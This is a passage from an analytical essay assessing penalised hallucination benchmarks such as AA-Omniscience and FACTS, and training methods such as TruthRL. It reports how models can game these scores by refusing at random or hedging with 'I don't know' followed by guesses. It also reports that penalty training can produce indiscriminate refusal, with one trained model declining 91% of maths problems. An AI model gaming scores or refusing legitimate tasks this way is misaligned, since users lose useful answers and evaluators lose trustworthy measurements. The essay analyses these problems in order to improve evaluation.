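### Agreement with other hallucination benchmarks

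If penalised scores measure a general tendency to hallucinate, two of them should rank models similarly, and each should agree more with the other than with a test of reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this kind of comparison for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. Hallucination was not one of the 11, so the study does not establish whether penalised scores agree in this way, but it offers a method for checking and some warnings.

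Model rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within each group. Having the same scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as having the same concept. Two hallucination benchmarks that both use language model graders might therefore agree partly because of the graders.

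Model rankings by accuracy on the Bias Benchmark for QA, where the right answer is sometimes "I don't know", agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other tests of bias. A typical question is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Similarly, a model may fail to abstain on a factual question because it misread the question, not because it is overconfident.

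Published results from two hallucination benchmarks rank GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in opposite orders, so someone choosing between the models could decide differently depending on which benchmark they used. On the FACTS test of answers from memory, GPT-5's counts give a net score of about 25 at a penalty of 1, and GPT-5.1's give about −2. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, GPT-5.1 came second with a score above zero, while GPT-5 scored about −10. Both tests ask short factual questions without tools, but differences in the questions, instructions or effort settings may explain the disagreement.

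A correlation between models' scores on two tests would not be enough to show that both tests measure honesty. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared how accurately 14 models described people and things in Chinese with how well they located hallucinations in other texts. The correlation was 0.83, which the researchers attribute mainly to both tasks relying on factual memory. Knowledge also has a large effect on net scores. If no model abstained, net scores would depend only on accuracy, so net scores on two tests would correlate exactly as strongly as accuracy on those tests. A better check would be whether, among models with similar accuracy on both tests, those that give fewer wrong answers on the first also give fewer on the second.

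Some evidence suggests that AA-Omniscience measures more than general capability. Jackson and colleagues compared its first results with the Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other evaluations. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, and the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. These are selected examples, and they give no correlation for all 36 models. Repeating the comparison with today's index would be partly circular, because the index now includes AA-Omniscience.

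### Private questions and search tools

The strongest result for AA-Omniscience is that its public and private questions give similar net scores. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on both sets. The correlation was 0.991, and the average scores differed by 0.2 points.

The result shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole test, but it is less informative about models that train on published questions. Artificial Analysis had dropped the questions it published for version 1, so the models had probably not seen the new public ones. The comparison will be more useful for future models, because a score ten points higher on the public questions than on the private ones would indicate that a model had trained on the public ones.

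If the 86 scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still mean that a model's private score typically differed by about 4 points from the value predicted from its public score. That difference is enough to swap two leading models. Because both sets use the same instruction and grader, their agreement can't show whether rewording the instruction would change the ranking.

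Artificial Analysis gives models no search tools on this test and doesn't publish results with search switched on. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a small comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives their net scores at a penalty of 1, before any extra training. CRAG and Natural Questions are sets of factual questions, and MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, requires the model to combine facts.

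| Question set | Llama, no documents | Qwen, no documents | Llama, with documents | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | −4.4 | −17.4 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Natural Questions | −5.2 | −32.4 | −5.8 | 9.0 |
| HotpotQA | −19.9 | −36.0 | −4.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSiQue | −54.2 | −68.8 | −60.5 | −51.3 |

Llama scores higher than Qwen on all four sets without documents, but lower on all four with them. Someone who used the scores without documents to choose a model for a system that retrieves them would have picked the wrong one. We can't tell from two small models how often this happens, but such a consistent reversal is a good reason to test models with the tools they will use.

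Jackson and colleagues defend testing without tools by arguing that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to recognise an acronym, and that a model that knows its limits will search when it should. Both points are plausible, and the experiment with retrieved documents doesn't contradict them, because it didn't measure how well the models choose when or what to search. They are reasons to expect a connection between the score and performance with tools, but its strength won't be known until someone measures both.

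### Raising the score without becoming more reliable

A weak model with a negative score can raise it to zero by refusing every question. Refusing questions at random also raises a negative score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding random answers reduces hallucinations without improving any decision. The table applies this to Model A from the earlier examples.

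| Model A | Correct | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 50 | 45 | 53% | 90% | 5 | −85 |
| Half withheld at random | 25 | 22.5 | 53% | 30% | 2.5 | −42.5 |

The hallucination rate falls by two thirds, although each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before. The net score moves halfway to zero, so random refusal lowers a positive score and raises a negative one. Most of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results had negative scores and could have raised them by refusing at random. Claude Fable 5.2's score, by contrast, would fall from 67 to about 34. At a penalty of 1, the net score is therefore now a good safeguard against indiscriminate refusal among the leading models, but it wasn't for most models in 2025.

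*Dr. No* (2026) reports that instructing models to abstain raised their average score on questions about images, in a test that credits both correct answers and proper refusals. The gain seemed to come from greater caution in general rather than better choices about which questions to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing models at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. An evaluator who has a confidence score for each answer can check this by keeping only the second model's most confident answers, up to 5% of the questions.

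Hedging can also raise a score. On AA-Omniscience, "I don't know" followed by two suggested names counts as an abstention. A model that responded this way to every doubtful question would avoid the penalties but still give readers many false names. Some readers would take the hedge as a warning and check the names, but others would copy the first one. For those readers, the model would be no more reliable than if it had answered outright.

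### Training on penalised scores

Another way to test a score is to train a model to raise it and see whether the model makes fewer errors elsewhere. TruthRL does this with the net score at a penalty of 1. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the rewards. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on CRAG alone, then tested them on the other question sets. They also trained a version in which abstentions earned −1, the same as wrong answers, so that only accuracy mattered. The table shows Llama's results without retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions.

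| Question set | Original, correct | Original, wrong | Accuracy reward, correct | Accuracy reward, wrong | TruthRL, correct | TruthRL, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (trained) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 38.7 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 43.8 | 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 | 53.9 | 40.2 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 | 64.7 | 16.4 | 83.6 | 8.2 | 16.0 |

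On the sets it hadn't trained on, TruthRL removed between a third and three quarters of the wrong answers, and at most 2.3 correct answers per 100 questions. The accuracy reward produced up to 8 more correct answers per 100 questions than TruthRL, but also far more wrong ones, as expected from the argument about guessing.

Three of the four sets were new to the model, but all contain short factual questions. GSM8K, the school mathematics set, is a harder test of transfer. The TruthRL model's wrong answers there fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its correct answers rose slightly. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed, raised Llama's net score on CRAG from 5 to 15 when documents were available. But on GSM8K, the R-Tuning model declined 91% of the problems and solved only 2%, down from 83% before training. A model can therefore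 improve on one penalised score while becoming much less useful on other tasks.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. Some figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 10 |
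|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and about one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but also 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to refuse everything. Mohamadi and colleagues also saw the trade-off between errors and correct answers when they trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it and did not match the separately trained versions.

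In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence along with its answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. This equals twice the average of the threshold scores derived earlier, so using it amounts to training on every penalty at once. The table compares training on HotpotQA with this reward and with a reward for correct answers alone. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and the last two columns are averages over six other question sets, including SimpleQA and GSM8K.

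| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correct answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The confidence-based reward barely reduced accuracy and more than halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions. Training on mathematics instead gave similar results on other subjects. Calibration error was 25 points, compared with 49 when only correct answers were rewarded, and accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 52.5%. But an error of 21 or 25 points is still large. A model that is nearly perfectly calibrated on its training questions can evidently be far too confident elsewhere, and Damani and colleagues note that it may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

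It is less clear whether such training teaches a model to recognise what it does not know. Wei, Yang and colleagues believe that TruthRL does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing TruthRL with the original model plus a separate program that withheld its least certain answers, so that both answered the same share of questions. The best such program samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. About 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, and the figure for the separate program was almost the same. The two were about equally good at choosing when to abstain, so TruthRL made fewer errors because its answers were better.

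Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a separate program to withhold doubtful answers. Their method did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons on factual questions, and on average the percentage of its given answers that were wrong was 1.5 points lower. Developers may therefore not need to put the penalty into training, but they still need a penalised score, or something like it, to decide how many answers the program should withhold.

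The two groups also disagree about how easily developers can adjust TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on how often the model answered. In the original experiments, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased the abstention rate from 15% to 34%. All of these experiments used models much smaller than those leading AA-Omniscience, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the leading models.

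### Evidence from professional users and deployed systems

Harvey found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. This is the best evidence that professionals care about hallucinations, and it supports penalising hallucinations in legal work. But Artificial Analysis, which cites the finding, doesn't report how many lawyers took part, how much a hallucination changed their preferences or whether they checked every claim. The checking matters since lawyers can't mark a memo down for a false statement they don't notice. The finding also doesn't show that a gate predicts preferences better than deducting a few points per error.

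Hallucinations do harm in practice. Norman and colleagues describe a court disciplining lawyers in 2025 after they filed documents citing invented cases, and chatbots giving voters wrong dates for early voting. These incidents show which errors matter, but not whether models with better scores make fewer such errors. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people used each model for similar work.

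OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT with browsing allow a rough comparison of GPT-5 and o3 in use. GPT-5 had the lower error rate, and it also scored higher on the FACTS test of answers from memory, with a net score of about 25 to o3's 16 at a penalty of 1. This agreement is weak evidence that the score predicts reliability, because two unrelated measures would rank two models in the same order half the time. The benchmark also greatly understates the difference between the models in ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than o3 on FACTS, while its rate of responses with a major error in ChatGPT was nearly 80% lower.

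Jackson and colleagues don't compare AA-Omniscience scores with errors in deployed systems or with users' decisions, and neither do the training experiments described above. The link between penalised scores and reliability in use is therefore mostly an assumption. A useful study would have experts check several hundred real responses from each of 20 or more models, then test whether net scores predict the number of serious errors better than accuracy does. It could also record how often users acted on the false claims, since convincing errors do more harm than obvious ones.

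### Accuracy on the same tests

People who already use penalised scores can reply that accuracy hasn't passed these tests either. Accuracy also depends on the prompt, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on SimpleQA showed. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning, which mostly report accuracy, hardly measure separate abilities. Accuracy also rewards guessing. In the TruthRL experiments, training Llama for accuracy without retrieved documents raised its average share of wrong answers from 53% to 63%.

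This is a convincing reason not to treat accuracy as the safe default until there is better evidence. If two models have similar accuracy and one gives far fewer wrong answers, a buyer with no other evidence should choose that one. But the reply only compares two imperfect scores, and neither score shows how often a model will mislead staff at a hospital or law firm. To estimate that, the hospital or firm would have to check a sample of the model's answers to its own questions, using the same instructions and tools as its staff.
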